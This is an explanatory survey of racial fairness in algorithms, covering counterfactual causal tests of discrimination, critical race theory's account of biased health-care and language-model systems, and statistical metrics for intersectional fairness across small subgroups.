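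Kohler-Hausmann objects that the image of a bundle of sticks implies that race as a whole would keep the same effects if one stick were changed. If the meaning of race depends on its parts and how they fit together, changing one part may change the whole. For example, being Black might not mean the same thing to an employer in a country where Black and white people had always lived in the same neighborhoods. Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, raised a milder doubt, endorsing the approach but suggesting that such studies alter the conditions in which people encounter race, not race itself. Both points limit what a study can claim, but neither is a reason not to run one, because a name can have a measurable effect on American employers even if that effect depends on American history.

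Computer scientists have also looked for a method that does not assume modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes backtracking counterfactuals. The usual method changes a person's race in the causal diagram while leaving earlier events alone. With backtracking, the researcher keeps all the arrows intact and works out what earlier circumstances would have had to be different for the person to belong to another group. This removes one assumption that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticized. The researcher still has to draw a diagram and decide what the social category in it refers to, and Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, doubt that categories such as race can be used coherently in this way. *Causal agnosticism about race* recommends withholding judgment on whether race is a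 cause at all, because studies of race so often violate the conditions for identifying a cause.

### What a researcher may conclude

Suppose a researcher sends a bank 2,000 loan applications with the same range of incomes and debts. Half have names common among white Americans and half have names common among Black Americans. The bank approves 600 of the first 1,000 and 480 of the second. Everyone in this dispute can accept that the names changed the approval rate by 12 percentage points.

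Greiner and Rubin would let the researcher say that the perception of race caused the difference, assuming that the names led the bank's staff to perceive race, that it does not matter how they came to perceive it, and that the names conveyed nothing else of importance. Sen and Wasow would let the researcher say that a racial cue caused the difference, without claiming that skin color or accent would have the same effect. Kohler-Hausmann would let the researcher say that the bank discriminated, so long as the researcher also argues that lenders should treat people with equal incomes and debts equally. Few would dispute that, and she thinks this is why people find such tests persuasive. She would not let the researcher say that the test had isolated race.

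The choice between these positions matters more if the names also suggest poverty. A researcher who follows Greiner and Rubin would look for names that suggest different races but the same class, and might then find a gap of only six points. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would ask why the other six points should not count if the bank refuses Black applicants because it assumes they are poor.

A name-swapping test cannot assess some decisions. A police chief deciding where to send patrols already knows the racial makeup of every district, so a researcher cannot step in before the chief perceives race. The test also leaves out differences between real applicants. A bank that ignored names would pass even if its income rule turned away many more Black applicants than white ones because the Black applicants earned less. Counterfactual fairness could detect this, but only for someone who accepts its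 causal diagram and the imaginary white borrowers it produces. Kohler-Hausmann and Hu do not accept them, and would have the researcher argue directly about whether a lender may penalize people for incomes that past discrimination has lowered.

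## How does critical race theory explain racial inequity in computing?

Long before researchers applied critical race theory to software, they could explain why a program that ignores race may still disadvantage Black people. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which appears in Stoyanovich's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called the cause preexisting bias, meaning bias that exists in society before anyone builds the system. Their examples included a loan program that marks down people from poor neighborhoods. They noted that such bias can enter a system even when everyone has good intentions.

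Critical race theorists have to offer more than the observation that biased data produce biased software. In computing, they have relied mainly on criticism of color-blindness, interest convergence, and first-person stories.

### A health-care program that ignored race

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Health systems apply such programs to about 200 million people a year. This one scores patients using the previous year's insurance claims, which include age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It does not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

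Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. To estimate the effect on admissions, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of automatically admitted patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

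The bias came from what the program predicted. Its makers wanted to find patients with the greatest medical needs, but they trained it to predict future medical costs. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. If care for a white patient with four conditions will cost $10,000 next year, and care for a Black patient with four conditions will cost $8,200, a program that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the white patient higher. The real program was well calibrated for cost, with about equal accuracy for both races, but poorly calibrated for health. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, care went on to cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

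Removing race from the inputs could not fix this, because the costs themselves differed by race. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues note that poorer patients can still struggle to get care because of transport, work and child care. They also cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care from Black doctors, and research on how doctors perceive Black patients' pain. They did not measure how much each factor contributed to the gap.

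The researchers then trained three new programs on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each program placed in the top 3 percent.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
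| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the difference by 84 percent, to 7,758.

The improved version was much fairer but still did not use race as an input, which counts against rejecting color-blindness altogether. But Obermeyer and colleagues needed patients' recorded race to discover the gap. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten leading programs, including this one, only by how accurately they predicted cost, which could not have revealed it.

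Statisticians can explain the whole episode without critical race theory. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* treats it as label bias, which occurs when the outcome a program learns to predict is a distorted measure of the outcome that matters. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that cost would have passed a conventional validity test as a reliable measure of how much care people use.

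Critical race theory has more to add about the remedy. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, commenting in the same issue of *Science*, objected to the idea that Black patients simply cost less and argued that the health system values them less. A better label gets more Black patients into the program, but it doesn't close the $1,801 gap in care for patients outside it. From what Freeman called the victim's perspective, the discrimination continues until that gap closes. Statisticians could agree, but they can correct label bias without taking a position on that question.

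### Color-blind racism

Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) uses the term "New Jim Code" for technology that reproduces racial hierarchy while appearing neutral or even progressive. The term alludes to the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, Watson-Daniels (2024) considers the book influential but finds it hard to turn its central ideas into specific scientific questions. She draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who described four ways people make racial inequality seem reasonable without expressing hostility.

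Bonilla-Silva called the first "abstract liberalism", which means applying principles such as equal opportunity without asking who has been denied opportunities. Naturalization means attributing a pattern such as segregated housing to people's natural preference for their own group. Cultural racism means blaming the habits of the disadvantaged group, and minimization means admitting that racism exists but giving it little weight. A hospital manager who assumed that Black patients cost less because they don't like going to the doctor would be using the cultural explanation.

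Watson-Daniels sees similar habits in fairness research. A discussion may begin with how to stop a health-care program from discriminating against Black patients and end with whether a program that considers race is unfair to white patients. Researchers also write "bias" when racism is the only kind of bias that motivated their work. She accepts the broader word for work that covers several kinds of inequality.

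Her account helps explain why engineers might mistake a race-neutral method for an objective one. But an explanation can fit one of Bonilla-Silva's categories and still be true. A researcher who attributes part of the spending gap to income may be right, and only evidence about patients and doctors can settle the question. Watson-Daniels mentions that the philosopher Derrick Darby has called for moral arguments against racial inequality that don't depend on what caused it.

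### Prejudice against a dialect

Language models provide a different test of color-blindness, because developers have trained them to avoid racist statements. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined whether prejudice remained when nobody mentioned race. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which psychologists play listeners the same message in different languages or dialects and ask what the speaker is like. They gave models tweets in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own grammar, and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, then compared the adjectives the models associated with the writers.

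Most of the models associated AAVE with worse traits than any human stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded since the 1930s. The associations were much more favorable when a prompt explicitly named Black people. Larger models showed no less prejudice against the dialect. Training on human ratings of the models' answers improved what they said openly about race but not their hidden associations, which widened the gap between the two. The models were also more likely to suggest less prestigious jobs for AAVE speakers, and to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials.

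Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, repeated the test on ten newer models whose weights are public, this time with decisions about housing. They used 260 sentences, each in four varieties of English, and asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbor or a roommate. For each adjective they calculated

q = score(adjective | dialect) − score(adjective | Standard American English)

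The score is the logarithm of the probability the model gives the adjective, adjusted for the adjective's length. If a model gives "risky" a probability of 2 in 1,000 after the AAVE sentence and 1 in 1,000 after the standard one, q is about 0.69. A positive q for a negative adjective indicates prejudice against AAVE.

All ten models associated AAVE with more negative adjectives than Standard American English. The results for Nigerian Pidgin were even worse. Nigerian Standard English, the variety taught and used in formal settings, did better than Standard American English when the models assessed tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. Both Nigerian varieties are spoken mainly by Black Nigerians, so race alone cannot explain the difference between them. Abdullah and Orji conclude that the models penalize both racial identity and low prestige. However, a language model wrote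 the Nigerian sentences and only two native speakers checked them, so the results for AAVE are more reliable.

The amount of bias researchers find in a language model also depends on how they test it. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets separately and then in pairs, and found more bias in the paired comparisons. An audit of single applications may therefore underestimate the bias when an employer asks a model to choose between two applicants.

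Biased data explains part of this. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that filters meant to improve training text disproportionately remove African American language, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. Critical race theory's criticism of color-blindness adds a reason to look beyond explicit statements about race, because an auditor who only asked the models directly about Black people would have concluded that later training had solved the problem.

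### Interest convergence and business incentives

Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues apply Bell's idea of interest convergence to technology companies, universities and their own field. They claim that these institutions make concessions on race mainly when doing so also benefits people who already have power.

One of their examples is Google, which first published the racial makeup of its workforce in 2014. Only 2 percent of its US employees were Black and 3 percent Hispanic, but commentators praised the company for its openness. The executive who had discussed the figures publicly later raised $40 million for his own company. By 2018, the Black and Hispanic shares had risen by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. In another example, one of the authors helped organize a racial justice conference without support from their university. The university promoted this work on its website for two weeks,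 but left out the author's remark that jobs the university had brought to the city had displaced people of color.

These examples do not fit Bell's theory very well. Bell was explaining the end of school segregation, a real gain for Black Americans, whereas Google's Black employees gained little from the published figures. The examples instead show institutions benefiting from the appearance of progress.

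A simpler explanation is that companies do what is profitable. If "people in power" means shareholders and their interest is profit, interest convergence adds nothing to this explanation. The two explanations differ only when profit conflicts with white people's status. Suppose a company expects equal profit from making its cameras work better on dark skin and from promoting Black engineers to senior jobs that their white colleagues expected to get. If it cared only about profit, it would do both, but Bell's theory predicts that the company would resist the promotions.

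Internal documents could help too, if they recorded the company's reasons before it acted. A costly concession that benefited no one in power would be evidence against the theory. Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues offer no such comparison, and they sometimes apply the idea very loosely, as when they wonder whether it also covers all-white teams who write about racism. They recommend that their professional society regularly publish the racial makeup of its leaders, members and authors, which would at least show whether announcements of progress lead to actual progress.

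The health-care program is also inconclusive. Its manufacturer appeared to make a sacrifice by agreeing to work on a fairer version that might predict cost less accurately, but it kept cost as part of the new label and had a reputation to protect once researchers had found the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues finished their account before the new version reached hospitals.

### Stories as evidence

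Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues tell nine stories from their own careers and link each to the tenets of critical race theory it illustrates. In one, reviewers asked an author to correct the grammar in quotations from interviews with people of color, which the author regarded as erasing the participants' voices. Filters on training text also encourage changing dialect into standard English, so the story highlights a decision that counting errors would not reveal.

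In another story, an Asian author often drove slightly over the speed limit, and a Black colleague kept remarking on it. The author wondered whether the colleague stayed under the limit to avoid being stopped by the police, and calculated that driving more slowly could add 15 minutes to each of her trips and eventually take weeks from her research. The story doesn't mention the author asking her about it. It suggests a possible effect of racism that few white researchers would think of, but someone would have to compare actual journeys to find out whether it exists.

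In the 1990s, the legal scholars Daniel Farber and Suzanna Sherry made the best-known objection to critical race theory's use of stories. They argued that a story may be untrue or atypical, that readers often can't check it, and that scholars should support stories with analysis. Randall Kennedy, a Black law professor at Harvard, had already questioned the belief that scholars of color write with a distinctive voice. He argued that authors' race should not count as a credential in judging their work.

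Delgado replied that nobody had asked for proof that the accepted story was typical. Defenders of the method also pointed out that official records leave out people whom institutions have ignored, so waiting for representative data can mean never learning about a harm. These are good reasons to listen to stories and publish them, but they don't make an untrue story easier to detect.

Adamu, an African researcher in human-computer interaction, objects to critical race theory in *What Are You Not Reading?*. He asks whose history and whose country define "the Black experience", and whether anyone may dispute an account given by a person with less power. He also worries that an American idea of race will crowd out ethnicity, religion and class, which may matter more elsewhere, though Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues had said plainly that they were writing about the United States. Part of his essay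 is dismissive, as when he calls the theory's proponents "race hustlers" after what he describes as a quick search on the subject. His question about disputing accounts is fair, and Watson-Daniels partly answers it. She recommends taking the experience of racial minorities seriously without assuming that every researcher of color is an expert on racism.

Some personal discoveries are easy to check because anyone can repeat the search that led to them. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), the information scholar Safiya Noble describes how a Google search for "black girls" returned pornography among its first results. She argues that people treat a search engine as a public source of information although an advertising company runs it. In 2016, other users noticed that an image search for "three Black teens" produced police photographs, while "three White teens" produced smiling children.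 Ogbonnaya-Ogburu and colleagues still got police photographs for "four Black teenagers" when they wrote their paper.

### Research on generative AI

Two studies from 2026 show how researchers now use these ideas. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared 91 research papers with 28 news articles, opinion pieces and reports. Its first author, Angela Smith, had also co-written *Critical Race Theory for HCI*.

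Of the 28 public sources, 25 blamed current policies and institutions for harm to Black people, and 21 blamed historical bias. Among the research papers, 55 blamed biased training data and 30 gave no cause. Seventy-eight papers recommended technical improvements, while 13 of the public sources recommended regulation. The text says that no research paper recommended regulation, but its table counts five. Fourteen papers involved Black communities directly, and only three of those treated community members as sources of knowledge.

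Smith and colleagues argue that researchers who look no further than the dataset to explain racial inequity will consider only technical remedies. One of their examples is a study that tested financial chatbots for prejudice against African American Vernacular English (AAVE) using an invented sentence that caricatured the dialect. They also found press reports of harms that researchers had neglected. According to one, Black students were falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork at more than twice the rate of their white or Latino classmates.

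The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers, since an engineer testing one model has less reason to discuss history than a columnist does. A technical study can also look beyond the dataset. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias from the label to unequal access to care without using critical race theory.

In *Stereotypically Yours*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied companion chatbots whose race users can choose. They told three models to answer psychological questionnaires as people of different races, genders, incomes and ages. All three scored Asian men 5 to 12 points higher than white men for submissiveness, on a scale from 16 to 80. The results for aggression, on a scale from 29 to 145, differed by model. Mistral's Ministral-14B scored Black men 21 points higher than white men, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-9B scored them 8 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano showed no reliable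 difference between Black and white men, but it scored poorer people 13 points higher than people with middle incomes. Wang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had deliberately reduced racial stereotypes but not those about class.

The researchers also had 12 users of AI companions choose a race for a chatbot and talk to two versions of it. They instructed one version to bring up its race naturally in conversation and the other not to claim or imply any race. Most participants preferred the second, and some thought it portrayed the race they had chosen more convincingly. The sample was small, but this reaction complicates the case against color-blind design. Several participants wanted a companion who shared their background, and at least one wanted subtler cultural references, but participants disagreed about which references were authentic and which were stereotypes.

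## Can intersectionality be written as a fairness metric?

Computer scientists have concentrated on fairness gerrymandering, which is the part of intersectionality that is easiest to count and the software equivalent of what happened in *DeGraffenreid*. Since 2017 they have proposed several formulas for detecting it. Philosophers dispute whether these formulas capture what Crenshaw and Collins meant. The formulas also have a statistical problem, because each attribute an auditor adds leaves fewer people in every subgroup.

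### A program that accepts only Black men and white women

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical population with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. A program accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
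| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The program accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it passes a test of equal acceptance rates on either attribute. The example is invented, but Kearns and colleagues found similar gaps between subgroups after applying standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often equalized results on single attributes but left large subgroup gaps.

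Nobody can require equal rates for every conceivable group, because any program that makes mistakes is unfair to the group consisting of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore considered only groups that a fairly simple rule about protected attributes can describe, such as Black women over 40. Their definition, subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population:

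share of population × |overall acceptance rate − group's acceptance rate| ≤ γ

The auditor chooses the limit, γ (gamma). In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, so their gap counts as 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A second version of the definition compares false positive rates instead of acceptance rates.

Multiplying the gap by the group's share of the population means that even a large gap counts for little if the group is small. Suppose a program accepts half of all applicants but nobody from a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. This 50-point gap counts as only 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. A 2-point gap affecting half the population counts as 0.01, or twice as much. If the auditor sets the limit at 0.01, any gap will pass for a group smaller than 1 percent. In a country of 300 million, such a group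 could have almost 3 million members.

Kearns and colleagues included the share for a statistical reason. An auditor who sees only a few members of a group cannot estimate its acceptance rate reliably, but can still estimate the rate multiplied by the share. This explains why the formula is convenient, but does not show that a large gap matters less when it affects fewer people.

### Searching millions of subgroups

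Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 subgroups if the auditor uses all ten at once, and 59,048 if the auditor also counts broader groups, such as women or Black women. Checking every group soon becomes impractical as attributes are added.

Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to a familiar machine learning problem. Suppose someone tries to guess which applicants the program accepted, knowing only their protected attributes. If the program accepts every group at the same rate, the attributes don't help. If a rule based on them predicts the decisions noticeably better than chance, the people who fit that rule are a group whose acceptance rate must differ from everyone else's. In the example, the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts every decision correctly.

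Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve the guessing problem in every case. Because the two problems are equivalent, no fast audit can guarantee that it will find the unfairness. But ordinary machine learning methods often do well at such problems in practice, and Kearns and colleagues used them to train fairer programs through a game between two algorithms. An "auditor" finds the group with the largest violation, a "learner" changes the program to reduce it, and they repeat. On a dataset about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the game produced programs with roughly equal false positive rates across a very large collection of groups.

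In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) replaced the auditor with optimization software that can prove it has found the worst subgroup. They used five datasets from a 2018 census survey of California, one of which had 12 protected attributes and 56,008,799 possible subgroups. When they searched the same broad class of groups as Kearns and colleagues' tool, they consistently found larger violations, even though their software ran out of time before proving these were the worst. The older tool may therefore certify a program as fair when it is not.

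They also trained programs by repeatedly finding a subgroup that broke the limit, forbidding that violation and retraining. They never had to constrain more than 47 subgroups. Accuracy fell modestly, and in some cases hardly at all. On new data, the violations were mostly less than one and a half times the limit.

With the limit used for this dataset, the method can protect at most 0.7 percent of the 56 million subgroups. Němeček and colleagues kept the weighting by population share and set the limit at 0.01, which cannot protect a subgroup with less than 1 percent of the population. Subgroups defined by the same set of attributes do not overlap, so at most 100 of them can each contain 1 percent or more. Twelve attributes form 4,095 such sets, so at most 409,500 subgroups are large enough to be protected.

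### Limiting the ratio between any two subgroups

Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, objected that weighting by size gives the least protection to minorities. They argued that an intersectional definition should consider several attributes, protect every combination of them, protect each attribute on its own, and protect minority groups. It should also treat systematic differences between groups as the result of oppression and correct them. Their own measure, differential fairness, limits the ratio between the rates of any two subgroups, i and j:

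e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome | subgroup i) / P(outcome | subgroup j) ≤ e^ε

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) measures unfairness. If every subgroup has the same rates, ε is zero. A subgroup's size does not affect ε.

Foulds and colleagues based the measure on the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a hiring process as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of another's. A ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an ε of ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22. The bank in the loan table approved group A at twice the rate of group B, so its ε is 0.69.

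Differential fairness is stricter than the four-fifths rule because it also compares refusal rates. A bank that approves 90 percent of one group and 72 percent of another just satisfies the rule. But it refuses 10 percent of the first group and 28 percent of the second, a ratio of 2.8, which makes ε 1.03.

A program that meets the limit for the smallest subgroups also meets it for all the broader groups. The approval rate for women is a weighted average of the rates for Black women, white women and so on, so it must lie between the lowest and highest of these. Foulds and colleagues illustrated this with an invented example about university admissions, using numbers adapted from a medical study.

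| Admitted | Gender A | Gender B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) | 315 of 357 (88%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) | 247 of 343 (72%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) | 562 of 700 (80%) |

Applicants of gender A do better within each race but worse overall, because most of them belong to race 2, which has the lower admission rate. ε is 0.23 for gender alone (about the level of the four-fifths rule), 0.87 for race alone, and 1.51 for the four subgroups. The last figure comes from the rejection rates, which were 31 percent for applicants of race 2 and gender B but only 7 percent for those of race 1 and gender A.

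Foulds and colleagues also trained programs with a penalty for exceeding a chosen ε. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from census records, they aimed for the four-fifths level. Accuracy fell from 83.9 to 82.3 percent. ε fell from 1.65 to 0.38 when calculated from the program's probabilities, but only from 2.12 to 1.68 when calculated from its yes-or-no predictions. At 1.68, one subgroup was still more than five times as likely as another to receive one of the two predictions. The method worked better on the COMPAS data. With a target of zero, it reduced ε for the yes-or-no predictions from 0.90 to 0.21, while accuracy fell from 70.0 to 68.6 percent.

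Requiring a program to correct every systematic difference depends on the assumption that groups do not differ much in their potential. For people who reject this assumption, Foulds and colleagues offer a more conservative measure, which counts only the unfairness that a program adds to what is already in its data. In the COMPAS data, ε was 0.55 for the recorded outcomes and 0.90 for an ordinary program's predictions, so the program added 0.35.

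### Multicalibration

Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed independently of Kearns and colleagues, applies to scores instead of decisions. It requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups such as women, Black women and Black women over 40. In each group, about 20 percent of the people with a score of 20 percent should repay their loans. An algorithm looks for a group whose scores are too high or too low, corrects them, and repeats this until it finds no more such groups. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) gives a formula that again multiplies the error by the group's share, so small groups get less protection. Multiaccuracy is a weaker requirement that concerns only each group's average score. A bank could meet it by giving half a group scores of 20 percent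 and the other half 80 percent when the true rates were the other way round. Neither requirement obliges a bank to approve groups at equal rates, so Foulds and colleagues consider multicalibration weaker than their own measure from a civil rights perspective.

### Ten people in each subgroup

Suppose an auditor has records of 10,000 people and ten yes-or-no attributes. With 1,024 subgroups, there are about ten people in each. If a bank approves five of the ten people in one subgroup, the measured approval rate is 50 percent, with a margin of error of

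1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.31

The margin of error is therefore about 31 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 81 percent. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 384 people in each subgroup, or more than 390,000 altogether. In practice, people are not spread evenly across the subgroups, so the total would have to be even larger.

Looking for the worst-treated subgroup makes the problem worse. Suppose the bank decides every application by tossing a coin. Among 1,024 subgroups of ten applicants each, about 11 would get no more than one approval by chance, and about 11 others would get at least nine. An auditor who compared the highest and lowest approval rates would find a gap of 80 percentage points or more, even though the program treats everyone alike.

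Differential fairness is especially vulnerable to this, because a single subgroup with no approvals makes ε infinite. Foulds and colleagues keep ε finite by adding imaginary people to each subgroup. With one imaginary approval and one imaginary refusal, 0 approvals out of 10 becomes 1 out of 12. But Němeček and colleagues point out that with many attributes, the result depends mainly on how many imaginary people the auditor adds. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) uses statistical models to estimate the rates better, and social scientists use multilevel models, which also draw on data from similar groups.

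In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether chance could explain a subgroup's gap in approval rates. They count the people approved and refused inside and outside the subgroup. If all four counts are at least 30, they use a standard significance test. Otherwise they simulate many pairs of approval rates compatible with the data, and report unfairness only if the middle 95 percent of the simulated gaps excludes zero.

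They also calculated how bad a small subgroup's results must be before the test can detect a disadvantage.

| Refusal rate in the population | Result needed in the subgroup |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 of 10 refused |
| 40% | 8 of 10 refused |
| 50% | 9 of 10 refused |
| 90% | 35 of 35 refused |

If an employer rejects 90 percent of all applicants, it would reject everyone in a subgroup of 35 by chance about 2.5 percent of the time. With fewer than 35 people in the subgroup, the test can't detect discrimination even if the employer rejects them all. This is a serious limitation because employers and universities that reject most applicants are among the ones people most want to audit.

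In his doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Ferrara argues that the usual practice of comparing a single estimate with a fixed cutoff produces false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. His tests reduce both errors, but a subgroup may pass only because it is too small to test.

### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

The choice of test therefore has moral consequences. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) propose three requirements for any intersectional metric. "Minimal justice" requires that the standard not be lower for some groups than for others. "Consistent conceptualization" requires that a metric apply the same idea of fairness throughout, so it cannot define fairness as equality and then allow severe discrimination against a few people. "Incentive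 compatibility" requires that a metric not reward anyone for avoiding data collection or for making predictions they know to be wrong.

Himmelreich and colleagues argue that subgroup fairness lowers the standard for small groups and discourages data collection. Suppose a program is right about 85 percent of people overall but only 15 percent of a small group. If the group makes up 1 percent of the data, the gap, weighted by the group's share, counts as 0.007. If the company collects more data and that share rises to 2 percent, the gap counts as 0.014, so the company looks twice as unfair even though the program has not changed. The additional data might also improve the program, so they trained programs on increasing amounts of data from small subgroups. Measured unfairness rose for every subgroup on two of the four datasets they describe. On the other two, it rose for nearly every subgroup,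 at least at first.

Their own proposal asks whether a program works well enough for everyone, not equally well. The auditor sets a minimum standard, such as 80 percent accuracy, and calculates a plausible range for each subgroup:

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n)

Here m is the measured accuracy and n is the number of people. An "optimist" considers the program unfair only if some subgroup's whole range is below the standard. A "pessimist" considers it fair only if every subgroup's whole range is above the standard.

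| People in the subgroup | Measured accuracy | Plausible range | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 46–94% | Fair | Unfair |
| 1,000 | 70% | 68–72% | Unfair | Unfair |
| 10 | 90% | 74–100% | Fair | Unfair |
| 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% | Fair | Fair |

A company judged by the optimist's measure has a reason not to gather data on small groups, as Himmelreich and colleagues admit. To test how much this mattered, they trained programs on 18 datasets, using 10 to 100 percent of the subgroup that determined the result. Both the optimist's and the pessimist's measures tended to rise with more data, because accuracy improved. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since they measured accuracy partly on the same people used for training, and some subgroups had only one or two members.

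The formula also fails for very small groups. If a subgroup has one member and the program is right about that person, the measured accuracy is 100 percent and the margin of error is zero, so the group passes even on the pessimistic estimate. A better formula would fix this. A more basic objection is that a program could be 99 percent accurate for white men and 85 percent accurate for Black women and still meet the 80 percent standard for both. Himmelreich and colleagues present their metrics as illustrations rather than finished tools.

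### Training on gaps that may be noise

Penalizing a program for every gap in its training data may also make it less accurate, because it is then trained to remove chance gaps that do not exist in the wider population.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) addresses this with a training method called SAFER, which mainly penalizes the part of a gap that chance cannot explain. A 20-point gap with a 15-point margin of error counts as 5 points, while the same gap with a 25-point margin counts as zero. The experiments measured accuracy by log loss, which is lower when a program gives high probabilities to what actually happens. For each method, the researchers recorded the lowest log loss it achieved while at least halving the gaps that chance could not explain.

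SAFER had the lowest loss on all five datasets. On Adult, where the 228 subgroups averaged 20 people each in the training data, its loss was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for the next best method, which penalized every gap. On the other four datasets, SAFER's advantage was between 0.001 and 0.009. The comparison favored SAFER because the researchers scored every method on the kind of gap SAFER was designed to reduce.

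Ignoring chance gaps seems to explain little of SAFER's improvement on Adult. Removing that feature hardly changed the results unless the fairness penalty was large. SAFER also penalizes gaps in something close to yes-or-no decisions, while the rival methods used probabilities, and removing this feature hurt the results much more. Relying on probabilities was also a weakness of Foulds and colleagues' results on Adult, because a program can give two subgroups similar average probabilities and still make very different decisions about them.

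Ignoring chance gaps mattered most on a dataset of 1,000 German borrowers, where the researchers could confirm almost no unfairness. SAFER kept the loss at about 0.53, the same as with no fairness penalty. When chance gaps were not ignored, a strong penalty raised the loss to 0.69, the same as giving every borrower a 50 percent chance. But SAFER does little to correct a real gap in a small subgroup if the data cannot confirm it, so the smallest groups still receive the least protection, this time because the evidence about them is weak.

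### Five algorithms on census data

If a subgroup is too small to learn from, a program might learn about its members from people who share some of their attributes. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) tested this in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, as part of a larger study of five fairness algorithms. Each experiment used only some of the study's five datasets, which came from the 2018 California census survey. Of 26 widely cited earlier papers proposing fairness algorithms, only seven reported results for more than one kind of attribute, such as race together with gender.

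For this test, Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary program on data from one subgroup at a time and measured how well it ranked Black women. In the table, a score of 50 is no better than chance and 100 is perfect.

| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time to work | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

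For income, it made little difference whose data the program learned from. For health coverage, training on data from Black women worked best, but a mixture of data from Black men and white women did almost as well. For travel time, no such mixture worked quite as well as data from Black women. This suggests an interaction, a joint effect of race and gender that their separate effects would not predict, although the results were noisy. Wang and colleagues caution that social causes cannot be inferred from a pattern in the data.

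Wang and colleagues also asked how finely to divide people during training. They gave the algorithms labels that treated Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten groups, such as Hmong and Cambodian, and then measured fairness across the finest groups. The finest labels did not always give the fairest results. In predicting travel time, Kearns and colleagues' algorithm gave the best result of all with only two groups. Wang and colleagues recommend choosing the training labels by experiment and measuring the results on the finest groups available.

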